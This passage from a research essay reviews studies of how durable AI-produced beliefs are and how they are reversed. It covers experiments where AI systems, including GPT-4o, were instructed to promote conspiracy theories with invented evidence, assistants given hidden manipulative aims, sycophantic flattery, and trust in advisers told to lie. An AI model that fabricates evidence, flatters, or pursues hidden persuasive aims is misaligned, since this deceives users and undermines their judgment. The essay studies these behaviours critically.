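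Even the unprepared students still thought, on average, that the truisms were probably true after reading a long attack on them, though their belief had weakened. They had presumably acquired these beliefs from parents, teachers and general experience, so a belief based on a few weeks of compliments might weaken more.

The attacks also consisted of arguments, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a patient who has heard objections and answers would resist a second assistant that offers only a warmer compliment. Practice in answering arguments may not prepare someone for flattery, because flattery contains no argument to refute.

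### After the cue has gone

Petty and Cacioppo expect persuasion through cues to fade unless something renews it, which is one reason advertisers and political campaigns repeat themselves. An assistant can easily renew it by complimenting the patient every day. Petty and Cacioppo also accept that enough exposure to a message and its cues might produce attitudes as lasting as those formed by careful thought. Most nudges depend on features of a particular setting and may stop working when someone leaves it, but a patient carries an assistant with her on her phone.

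A cue can also have lasting effects by getting someone to act. Petty and Cacioppo suggest that after people buy a product or vote for a candidate, they know more about their choice and have more reason to think about new information on it. The attitude they then form may outlast the cue. Similarly, a student nudged to eat fruit may keep eating it after the cafeteria rearranges the food, because she has found that she likes it. A patient who takes a pill because her assistant complimented her may start measuring her blood pressure and reading about the drug, and so find evidence that the assistant never gave her.

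A message can become more persuasive over time because people forget the source that made them doubt it, or stop connecting the two. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. A patient might dismiss a claim about a drug because she read it in the manufacturer's advertisement. A month later, she remembers the claim but not the advertisement, and finds it more believable.

Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish this from the relative sleeper effect, in which the gap between two sources' effects narrows because the more trusted source's effect fades. Suppose a doctor moves people's opinions by 4 points and an advertisement moves them by 1. If the doctor's effect drops to 2 while the advertisement's stays at 1, the gap has shrunk although nobody is more persuaded than before. A true sleeper effect would require the advertisement's effect to rise above 1.

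Chaiken saw no sign that the unlikable administrator became more persuasive with time. She suggested that the effect may need moderate interest. People with little interest don't take in the arguments, so the arguments can't persuade them later, and very interested people may pay too little attention to the source to be put off by it.

The flattering assistant is the opposite case, because its user likes the source but the message has little support. If she believes the message only because she likes the assistant, forgetting the source should weaken her belief. But some experiments have found that when people concentrate on the speaker, a credible speaker with weak arguments can become more persuasive over time. This seems to happen because people remember the speaker better than the arguments. A patient who remembers her assistant fondly but forgets how little it told her about the trials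 might therefore grow more confident. If she remembers the claim but forgets who made it, learning about the assistant's methods may not weaken her belief, because she won't know that the belief came from the assistant.

### One process or two

The evidence is harder to interpret if cues and arguments aren't different kinds of influence. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) list credentials, party membership, audience reactions and the number of arguments among the cues people use as shortcuts. They add that people differ in how reliable they think a shortcut is in a given situation. Relying on a cardiologist's credentials, for example, is something like weighing evidence.

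Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenge the two-route models with a single-route theory. On their view, a speaker's expertise and a trial result are both information that people can draw conclusions from, with much or little thought. If they are right, a cue could produce a lasting belief in someone who thought hard about it and considered it relevant. A patient might spend an evening reflecting on how well her assistant understands her and become firmly convinced that its medical advice is sound.

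If cues themselves produce weak beliefs, as one kind of theory holds, the flattered patient's belief should be fragile however much she thinks about the compliments. If only the amount of thought matters, as the other kind holds, a manipulator could make the belief last by getting her to dwell on the compliments.

Much research supports other parts of the elaboration likelihood model, but that doesn't establish its prediction about how long persuasion lasts. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, for example, concerns the prediction that argument quality matters more when people process a message carefully. That prediction is about initial persuasion, and it could hold even if the one about durability fails.

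In the thesis *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, Lindenberger (2025) separates objective measures of elaboration, which try to capture how much someone thought, from subjective ones, which capture how much she feels she thought. Petty and Cacioppo expect the feeling alone to increase confidence. The flattering assistant tells its user that she obviously thinks hard about her health. If she believes it, she may hold her view as confidently as if she had studied the trials, but she would still have no answer to an objection.

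### Thinking hard about a bad argument

The main difficulty in using this research to support the fragility argument is that elaboration is not the same as rationality, since someone can think long and carefully about a misleading argument. Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam, one who has studied and relates each question to what he remembers, and one who guesses by rules such as "the answer is seldom (a)". The student who studied is more likely to be right and to give the same answer again, but they warn that his reasoning won't necessarily be "logical or rational".

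They also distinguish relatively objective thinking from thinking that favours one conclusion, though both can count as high elaboration. A couple choosing their first mortgage want the best loan and don't mind which bank offers it. Parents deciding whether their child is a delinquent may think just as hard while looking for reasons to say no.

What counts as an argument in the model depends on what a person considers relevant. Petty and Cacioppo describe a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in majestic mountains above a list of 20 reasons to buy the brand. A teenage smoker who wants to look tough may consider the mountains relevant and think about them carefully. A teenager who doesn't smoke may be briefly impressed just because the list is long. The scenery influences the smoker through the central route and the list influences the non-smoker through the peripheral route, regardless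 of whether either bears on the merits of smoking.

The peripheral route can also be sensible. Petty and Cacioppo count trusting an expert as peripheral, and even inferring that a speaker who argues against his own interests is probably honest. That inference takes some thought and is often good evidence, but the person who makes it hasn't examined the speaker's arguments.

A person can therefore have good reasons for a belief without having thought carefully about it, or think carefully and still lack good reasons. The table compares two simple predictions for the medicine example, one assuming that good reasons make beliefs last and the other that careful thought does.

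| How the patient comes to believe in a medicine | If good reasons make beliefs last | If careful thought makes beliefs last |
|---|---|---|
| She studies sound trial results | Lasting | Lasting |
| She takes a reliable cardiologist's word without much thought | Lasting | Fragile |
| She studies a detailed but misleading argument | Fragile | Lasting |
| She responds to compliments without much thought | Fragile | Fragile |

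The first and last rows don't show which prediction is right, because one has both good reasons and careful thought and the other has neither. The fragility argument's comparison of the explaining assistant with the flattering one has the same problem. Each middle row has only one of the two, so the predictions differ there, and in both rows the elaboration likelihood model supports the prediction based on careful thought.

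Persuasion experiments seldom settle the matter, because the arguments in them need not be true. Petty and Cacioppo say that researchers can construct strong arguments for a topic "even if that requires fabricating information". Fransen and colleagues told their students afterwards that they had written all the essays for the experiment, both those protecting the students' beliefs and those attacking them, and had not based them on the truth. Chaiken's more thoughtful students kept their new opinions for ten days, although some had read the doubtful advice that people should sleep much less than eight hours.

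The model therefore predicts that skilled sophistry will produce durable beliefs. A hostile assistant could give a patient a long, clear and false account of why a useless pill prevents strokes, encourage her to think of examples, and supply answers to everything her doctor is likely to say. She could then explain and defend her belief, and would have practice resisting the evidence against it. According to the model, she would be much harder to persuade out of it than someone who had only heard compliments.

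A benevolent manipulator could do the same for a medicine that works. It might invent a simple story about how the drug cleans the arteries, because patients remember such a story more easily than trial results. A patient who thought carefully about the story would hold a true belief, that the drug works, which might last for years and withstand much argument. But a critic of the medicine could undermine that belief by honestly showing her that the story was false.

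## Experiments on how long AI-produced beliefs last and how they are reversed

A belief that rests on invented evidence may collapse when someone exposes the invention. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The participants then exchanged typed messages, typically for five to ten minutes, with an AI system that the researchers had randomly instructed to argue for or against the theory.

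The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, without most of its safeguards. The instructions allowed it to make up evidence for either side. When it argued for a theory, people's confidence rose by 13.6 points on average. When it argued against one, their confidence fell by 12.1 points. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising confidence by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

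Large changes were, however, more common when the system argued against a person's theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in that condition, compared with 7% when the system argued for the theory. So the truth may have some advantage in producing large changes, though the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

The system made about 13 checkable claims per conversation about the participant's theory, and it did not rely mainly on flattery whether it argued for or against the theory. When it argued against a theory, most of its claims were accurate, which is close to rational persuasion, although it was also instructed to sound like a confident expert. When it argued for a theory, about a quarter of its supporting claims were false. People then responded to apparent evidence they had little chance to check, so the influence was mixed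 and often deceptive. The flattered patient's belief is different because it rests on compliments that nobody presented as evidence.

### Exposing the deception

After the misled participants rated their theories again, the researchers told them that the AI might have given them false or invented information. A new instance of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, participants' confidence in their theories fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below the starting level.

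One participant was initially 49% confident that the government puts chemicals in the trails behind aircraft ("chemtrails") to control people's behaviour. After the AI supplied fabricated evidence, this rose to 99%. After a second conversation explaining that the trails are ordinary condensation, it fell to 10%. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and most participants' confidence changed much less.

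This supports the fragility argument for beliefs that are corrected immediately, since a few minutes of conversation undid the effect of an earlier conversation of similar length. The result might have been different a month later. By then, people might have forgotten most of the false evidence, which would have made them easier to correct. They might also have defended the theory to friends or found their own reasons for it, which would have made them harder to correct.

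The correction also told people that their source had misled them and gave them evidence against its claims. Either could have lowered their confidence. Outside an experiment, people who have been misled rarely get both such an admission and a point-by-point rebuttal.

People's final confidence being below their starting point is less surprising given that the correction was partly an argument against the theory. Such an argument lowered confidence by 12.1 points in people who had heard nothing in the theory's favour. Misled people finished only about 6 points below their starting point, leaving a gap of about 6 points between the two groups. In the second experiment, the gap was nearly 10 points. Some of the misleading case may therefore have continued to influence people after the correction, as misinformation often does. The gap could also have arisen because the correction dealt with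 particular false claims, while the other group heard a full case against the theory.

The main problem with using these results for the fragility argument is that nobody argued against the beliefs of the group led towards the truth. In the first three experiments, that group had no second conversation. In the fourth, they had one, and their confidence in the conspiracy theory stayed lower. But the second AI only looked for false statements by the first and didn't argue for the conspiracy theory. If it had, it might have raised their confidence as much as it lowered the other group's.

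The first experiment also gives a reason to doubt that AI-produced beliefs are isolated. Both kinds of conversation affected people's belief in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed. The misled participants' beliefs therefore seem to have had some connection to the rest of what they thought, and a correction could still reverse them.

### Requiring accurate claims

In a third experiment with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Confidence in a conspiracy theory rose by only 4.6 points when the model argued for it, roughly a third of the increase in the first experiment. Confidence still fell by 11.0 points when the model argued against the theory. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they had not registered a separate plan for this experiment.

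The rule worked partly by changing what the system argued for. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support a theory, it made little or no real case for it, and often argued against the theory while laying out accurate facts. People in those conversations became 14.4 points less confident. Even when the system followed its instructions, it raised confidence only about two-thirds as much as it had without the rule.

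When a fluent AI was free to invent evidence, debate gave the truth no advantage in the average size of the change in belief, contrary to Scott Alexander's hope that logical debate would favour the side that is right. Requiring the AI to be accurate restored some of that advantage, but it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised confidence by about 11 points without the accuracy requirement and 5 points with it.

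The fourth experiment tested four newer models, all allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised confidence in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to support it, and confidence fell by 14.0 points. An attacker who controlled an assistant's instructions would therefore have had more trouble promoting a conspiracy theory with GPT-5.2 than with the other three.

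### Ten months later

The conspiracy experiments measured the misled participants' beliefs in a single sitting, and leaving people misinformed for months would have been hard to justify. The best longer-term evidence comes from experiments on political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The persuaders tried to convince British participants of policy positions in typed conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

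In September 2026, the researchers contacted these participants again, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions once more, most after about ten months. The table gives the average effect on agreement with the policy, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political conversation.

| Persuader | Effect at first | Effect at follow-up | Range of uncertainty at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
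| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI systems had lost most of their effect, but some of it was still detectable. The human persuaders' effect was not.

The AI systems' effect did not appear to fade faster than the human debaters' effect, although Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect it would. About 14% of the AI systems' effect remained, compared with 5% of the debaters'. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions formed with less scrutiny fade faster, and people may have had less opportunity to question what the AI was telling them. In the first two experiments, the AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half.

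This is a weak test of the theory, though. If we treat the first measurements as exact, the ranges in the table mean the AI systems could have kept 3% to 26% of their effect and the humans 0% to 26%, so the AI's effect could have faded somewhat faster without the researchers detecting it. The researchers also hadn't planned the follow-up in advance, and they couldn't be sure that people had scrutinised the AI's arguments less.

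The influence in these conversations was a mix of rational and non-rational persuasion. The AI systems were instructed to persuade by giving information, and the number of checkable claims they made, true or false, best predicted their success. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People also couldn't tell when an AI was being inaccurate. Their suspicion that it had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had actually made up.

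A large number of claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add to the effect, or one might happen to match what a particular listener cares about. People might also treat the number itself as a cue that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

In their last experiment, which measured behaviour, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave everyone who came back another £1 and found no detectable effect of either kind of conversation. Acting on a cue can sometimes make an attitude last, but one small donation doesn't seem to have been enough to do that.

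### How fast the effects fade

Earlier follow-ups were shorter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on British adults' political opinions remained after one month. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior author of the research, put the figure at around half in Britain and a third in the United States. Another team had followed people for two months after an AI argued against conspiracy theories they believed.

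Together, the one-month and ten-month results suggest that most of the effect disappears early and a small part lasts much longer. If the effect had shrunk by the same proportion every month and 14% was left after ten months, about 82% would have been left after the first month (0.82^10 ≈ 0.14). The British study found about half that much. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

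An average can't show how the remaining change in opinion is distributed. Everyone might keep a small part of the original change, or about one person in seven might keep all of it while the others return to their earlier views. The second possibility would matter more to anyone worried about manipulation, because a few people would have changed their minds for good.

Henderson and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the effect of repetition remained after a month, a smaller share than in either of the AI studies at the same point. This difference fits the fragility argument's prediction that the effects of arguments outlast those of a cue, but it could also be due to differences between the tasks. Henderson and colleagues' participants read obscure trivia once, while those in the AI studies had whole conversations about political issues. People might remember a conversation about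 politics for longer even if it contained no arguments.

During these follow-ups, participants would have come across opposing views in the news or from friends, but the researchers didn't control what they heard or try to reverse their opinions. The results therefore show how much of an opinion lasts in ordinary life, but not how well it would withstand a deliberate attempt to reverse it.

### Persuading without facts

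One experiment comes close to benevolent manipulation because an AI tried to move people away from conspiracy theories without giving them evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which features of a conversation weaken belief in such theories. The researchers recruited believers, whose confidence averaged about 82 out of 100, and varied one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
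|---|---|
| Ordinary version, with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI tries to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants hear that they are having a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| The AI uses no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was reliably weaker than the ordinary one. The other differences could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to detect differences smaller than about 6 points.

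Without facts, the AI relied more on stories and metaphors, and on asking people to consider how their belief affected others. It still told them that the theory was false, which is some evidence for anyone with good reason to trust the AI. Apart from that, this version used mostly non-rational influence, while the other versions used mostly rational persuasion. This version was about a third as effective as the ordinary one. In a second experiment, people who talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, became 1.4 points less confident, so part of the 3.8-point fall may not have come from persuasion.

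Vanguard reports a similar result for election campaigns, where chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. These results weaken the practical case for benevolent manipulation, because a developer has little reason to flatter patients if explaining the trials would convince more of them. But the AI in *Just the Facts* sent each person only three messages. An assistant that had been friendly to a patient for a year might do much better without facts than one she had just met.

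In the same experiment, knowing beforehand that the AI wanted to change people's minds didn't detectably make its evidence less persuasive to them. This makes sense because a trial result is just as informative when it comes from someone who wants to persuade you. Compliments might lose their effect once people know what they are for, but the experiment didn't test this, since no version had the AI announce its aim and then use no facts.

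*Just the Facts* measured belief immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the small change the AI produced without facts would have faded sooner than the larger change it produced with them, or how well either would have held up against someone arguing the other side.

### Hidden aims

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a study closer to everyday use, in which 1,035 Americans asked an AI assistant for ordinary advice. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant a hidden aim. Some aims served the system's owner, such as steering users towards a purchase or getting them to reveal personal data, while others were meant to support the user's wellbeing.

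The second group resembles the flattering assistant more than anything in the conspiracy experiments, since its hidden influence was meant to help. But the study compares good aims with bad ones, and an assistant with either aim can use evidence, emotional appeals or both, so the influence is best classed as mixed. If people responded more to one aim than the other, the advice itself could explain the difference, because some conclusions are easier to accept than others. To learn whether reasons protect a belief, researchers would need to keep the conclusion the same and change only how the assistant argued for it.

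### The missing experiment

None of these studies produced the same true belief by both routes and then attacked it by both. The table shows what they covered.

| What produced the belief | Nobody attacked it | Someone answered it with evidence | Someone attacked it with flattery or another cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate arguments against a conspiracy theory | People were followed up after two months | An AI corrected any false claims but did not defend the theory | Not tested |
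| Misleading arguments for a conspiracy theory | Not tested | An AI reversed it at once, after researchers disclosed the deception | Not tested |
| Many claims of mixed accuracy about policies | Part of the effect remained after one month and after ten | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stories and appeals to empathy, without evidence | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The last column is empty, although the fragility argument depends on it. So is the bottom row, which is the closest to flattery.

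To fill these gaps, researchers could extend the test described earlier, in which people who were either informed or flattered face contrary evidence or contrary flattery from a second assistant. They could choose a medicine that lowers the risk of stroke and recruit people who are unsure whether it does. The informed and flattered halves would each also need a group whose belief goes unchallenged, to show how much the belief fades by itself, which makes six groups. The second assistant should have a different name and manner, so that people don't transfer their trust from the first.

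Making the informed and flattered groups equally confident at the start would be hard, because *Just the Facts* suggests that the explaining assistant would have a larger effect. Researchers could use a pilot study to adjust the conversations, shortening the explanation or adding several days of flattery, until the groups' average confidence matched. This would be better than analysing only people who ended up at, say, 80% confidence. Anyone whom a few compliments could move that far may be unusually easy to influence, and a second flatterer would probably move them back whatever the first assistant had done.

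Weak flattery would also make the experiment very large. In the first conspiracy experiment, the reported margins of error imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. With that much variation, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

6,272 / *d*².

Suppose that both assistants raise confidence by 10 points, and that a second flatterer then lowers it by 8 points in the flattered group and 4 points in the informed group. The difference is 4 points, so each group needs about 390 people, or about 2,350 for all six. Now suppose that flattery raises confidence by only 3.8 points, as conversation without facts did in *Just the Facts*, and that the researchers weaken the explanation to have the same effect. If a second flatterer removed three-quarters of the flattered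 group's gain and half of the informed group's, the difference would be about 1 point, and each group would need more than 6,000 people.

Researchers would also have to check that flattery had installed the flattered group's belief. People who had already heard about the medicine might respond to a compliment by remembering what they knew. To check, researchers could have the same assistant use flattery to persuade another group of the false claim that the medicine does nothing. If flattery worked about as well in both directions, its effect probably didn't depend on people's knowledge. The researchers would have to correct the second group's beliefs before the participants went home, as in the conspiracy experiments.

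If the medicine works, there will be little honest evidence against it, so to attack the belief with evidence, the second assistant would have to select misleading results or invent a trial. A person who ignored a fake trial would keep her true belief, but she might also have ignored a real one. Researchers could avoid this problem by repeating the experiment with a treatment on which good trials disagree and checking which group responds to the evidence on both sides.

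Experiments should also separate the effect of discovering the influence from the effect of a rebuttal, which the conspiracy experiments combined. Some participants could learn only how the first assistant had persuaded them, without hearing anything new about the medicine. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a design that partly does this. Participants get advice from a manipulative AI, with or without labels identifying its tactics, then learn about its hidden incentive and judge the advice again. Since every participant talks to the same manipulative AI, the design can't show whether advice backed by evidence would hold up better after a similar disclosure.

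Finally, half of the attacks should come a month after the first conversation, when many of the informed people may have forgotten the trial results. That would show whether having once known the reasons for a belief still protects it after they are forgotten.

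## Evidence on whether people learn to follow cues and trusted sources

The habit argument predicts that an assistant that flatters people into true beliefs will leave them easier to mislead. They could come to trust that assistant, extend their trust to other assistants, or respond more to flattery from anyone. Strictly, the argument is about the last of these, but a hostile system could exploit the trust as well.

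### Advice from a source with a track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people's reliance on a single source changes with experience. In four experiments, participants answered up to 30 two-choice puzzles, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that speeds up. They then discussed five of them with an adviser in short typed conversations and answered each again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

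The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, which also used human advisers. The researchers told the model to persuade people and allowed it to lie. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded people in the last conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Did people see the correct answers? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
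|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, AI | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third, AI | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| Fourth, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| Fourth, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students, the third had 420 students, about half of whom had conversations, and the fourth had 263 American adults who received advice. The third experiment's percentages are lower because its last puzzle was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). In the first two experiments, the last puzzle was one students had little idea how to answer, and their confidence averaged just over 20%.

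People who saw the correct answers relied more on an AI that had been right, but its record made no detectable difference for people who didn't see them. In the third experiment, the AI that had always been wrong even did slightly better than the one that had always been right, though that gap could easily be due to chance. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which a user who never notices an assistant's failures never lowers her estimate of it.

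The students did resist some false claims without being shown the answers. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded students who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But students who had heard it argue only for falsehoods trusted it no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A patient might likewise reject an odd claim about painkillers and still believe everything else her assistant tells her.

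Even people who knew that the adviser was often wrong couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, someone had told the consistently wrong AI to argue for wrong answers, but the people who used it thought this about as likely (5.9 on a seven-point scale) as that the AI had made mistakes (5.7). Users of a hijacked assistant might therefore attribute its bad advice to a malfunction.

### False advice after a good record

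A hijacker could exploit people's trust in a source that has always been right. In the first experiment, an AI with a perfect record persuaded people of a false answer in 96% of 24 trials, compared with 71% of 21 trials for an AI that had been right half the time. These samples are tiny, and the participants had weak opinions to begin with. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

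The third experiment is a harder test, because the AI's last answer was always false and the students felt sure of the true one. When students had seen the correct answers to the earlier questions, an AI that had always been right on those questions persuaded 67% of them to give up the true answer, compared with 21% for an AI that had always been wrong. These two groups totaled 106 people. GPT-4.5 also stopped defending the false answer in about 8% of the conversations in this experiment, so a model that followed its instructions more reliably might have misled more people.

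This is good evidence that people learn how far to trust a particular source, and that a source with a good record can mislead them. It isn't evidence against flattery in particular, because the AI's good record came from correct answers, as it would for an honest assistant that explains its answers.

It is less clear whether a good record makes people more trusting than they were at the start. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. In the last, after a perfect record, it persuaded 90%, but the difference was not statistically reliable. An exploratory comparison that better matched how often the AI was arguing for the truth found a rise from 74% to 90%, though this became uncertain with a larger comparison group. The researchers conclude that reliance on AI starts high and that people mostly lose trust rather than gain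 it.

The earlier calculation assumed a user who starts at 50%. Suppose instead that she starts as if she had already seen eight true claims and two false ones, so she gives the next claim an 80% chance of being true. After four more true claims, her estimate is 12/14, or 86%. After four false ones, it is 8/14, or 57%. False claims therefore lower her trust much more than true ones raise it. In this model, a benevolent manipulator affects her mainly by never giving her a reason to become more guarded.

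However, the third experiment suggests that trust can also grow when there is room for it. After the AI had built a perfect record, it misled 67% of the people who had seen the correct answers and only 38% of those who hadn't. Jones and colleagues report no test of this comparison, but with roughly 50 people in each group, a 29-point gap is unlikely to be chance. People who saw the correct answers learned that the AI had been right, but also that two of their own four confident answers had been wrong, so some of them may have lost faith in themselves instead of gaining faith in the AI.

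### Compliments and careful thinkers

Jones and colleagues also had another AI model label the persuasion strategies in all 3,563 conversations. The AI advisers complimented people's intelligence or reasoning in about a third of their conversations, and the human advisers did so in about 3%. When an AI disagreed with someone, it was more likely to persuade them if it flattered them, even after the researchers controlled for its other strategies. The odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when its first message included a compliment. For example, if advisers persuaded 70% of people without an opening compliment, the corresponding rate with one would be about 85%.

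The researchers didn't decide at random who received compliments. An adviser may flatter people who already seem to be starting to agree, in which case their agreement causes the flattery. Looking only at the first message, and controlling for what the participant had just written, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Flattery also wasn't necessary for persuasion. GPT-5 used it in only 8% of its conversations, against 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same puzzles, and still persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record.

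If the habit argument is correct, compliments should work better in the fifth conversation than in the first, at least when the adviser has been right in between. Jones and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their result suggests that flattery may help an adviser persuade, but it doesn't show whether people become more responsive to flattery over time.

People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, the AI succeeded about 4 percentage points less often with participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a short questionnaire about how much they enjoy such thinking. Participants who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability answered more of the puzzles correctly at the start, but they were no harder to persuade than others. So a patient's willingness to think about what her assistant tells her may protect her more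 than what she already knows.

If flattery reduced that willingness, it would support the worry that people lose skills they don't use. But participants filled in the questionnaire only once, after their conversations, so the experiments can't show whether an adviser changed how much anyone enjoyed thinking.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a system's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found it in many kinds of advice from 11 AI models, which endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. Participants in one read an AI's response to an imagined dispute, while those in the other discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight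 rounds.

In both experiments, people who received sycophantic responses became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more, rated its responses about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. This is direct evidence that a single flattering encounter can increase trust in the system. But Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do and didn't observe whether they came back or believed the system's next claim. Their AI also told people what they already wanted to hear, whereas the flattering assistant moves a patient towards something she doubted.

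Longer studies are a better test of whether people form a habit. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. If flattery trained people to follow it, its effect on them should have grown over the three weeks.

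Throughout the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI reported being more likely to act on its advice than people who used the other two AIs, but this intention didn't increase over time. Of the measures that the researchers took after every conversation, only the feeling of being understood increased. People also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the sycophantic AI as to friends and family, but that shift appeared early and persisted.

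The sycophantic AI also didn't reduce people's intellectual humility (roughly, their readiness to admit they might be wrong) compared with the neutral one. Clifford would have expected some damage to character. But three weeks may be too short for such damage to show, and humility isn't the same as care in weighing evidence. And the AI kept no memory between conversations, so it couldn't build on what it had learned about a person, as a patient's own assistant might.

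In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who had talked over a problem with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had discussed it enough, and expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it. This could matter to a hijacker because friends are often the people who would question a hijacked assistant's advice. However, over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one.

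Much of this evidence depends on what people say about their trust and intentions, which can differ from what they do. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people rated their likelihood of following the consistently wrong AI's advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, even though they had just followed it 61% of the time.

### From one AI system to AI in general

The best evidence that trust spreads beyond one system comes from the experiments in which an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues asked participants before and after the conversation how far they agreed with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT". In the first experiment, agreement rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whom the AI had argued into a theory, and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of one. Participants gave the second rating before the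 researchers told them that the AI might have lied.

So people trusted AI in general more after an AI had misled them, often with invented evidence. It is uncertain whether their trust rose more than that of people whose AI argued against the theory. The difference was small, and the paper's abstract conflicts with its pooled analysis, which describes trust as slightly higher after conversations against a theory. Nobody in these experiments talked to an AI about a neutral subject, so any agreeable conversation with a chatbot might have the same effect.

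The rise may also be too small to help a hostile system much. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction. Each standard deviation of trust went with a 5.4-point wider gap between where the AI could move someone by arguing for a theory and where it could move them by arguing against it. A rise of 0.52 on the trust question is about a third of a standard deviation. If trust caused the wider gap, this rise would add about 1.8 points to it, or roughly one point in each direction. The gap was already 17.5 points for the quarter of participants whom the AI could move least.

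Costello and colleagues also found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade. This counts against the idea that experience with AI generally makes people easier to persuade, although frequent users may have noticed more of its mistakes or may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

People may accept what AI says partly because of what they already believe about it. Geoff Tomaino, who studies consumers at the University of Florida, describes experiments on this in *From People to Prompts* (2026). Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

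Tomaino traces this to a common belief that nobody can change an AI's mind, either because it has no real opinions or because someone has fixed them in advance, so people see little point in arguing with it. This shows that people respond this way to AIs in general, so a hostile AI would benefit without any preparation. It doesn't show that people learned the response from earlier AI systems, let alone from flattering ones.

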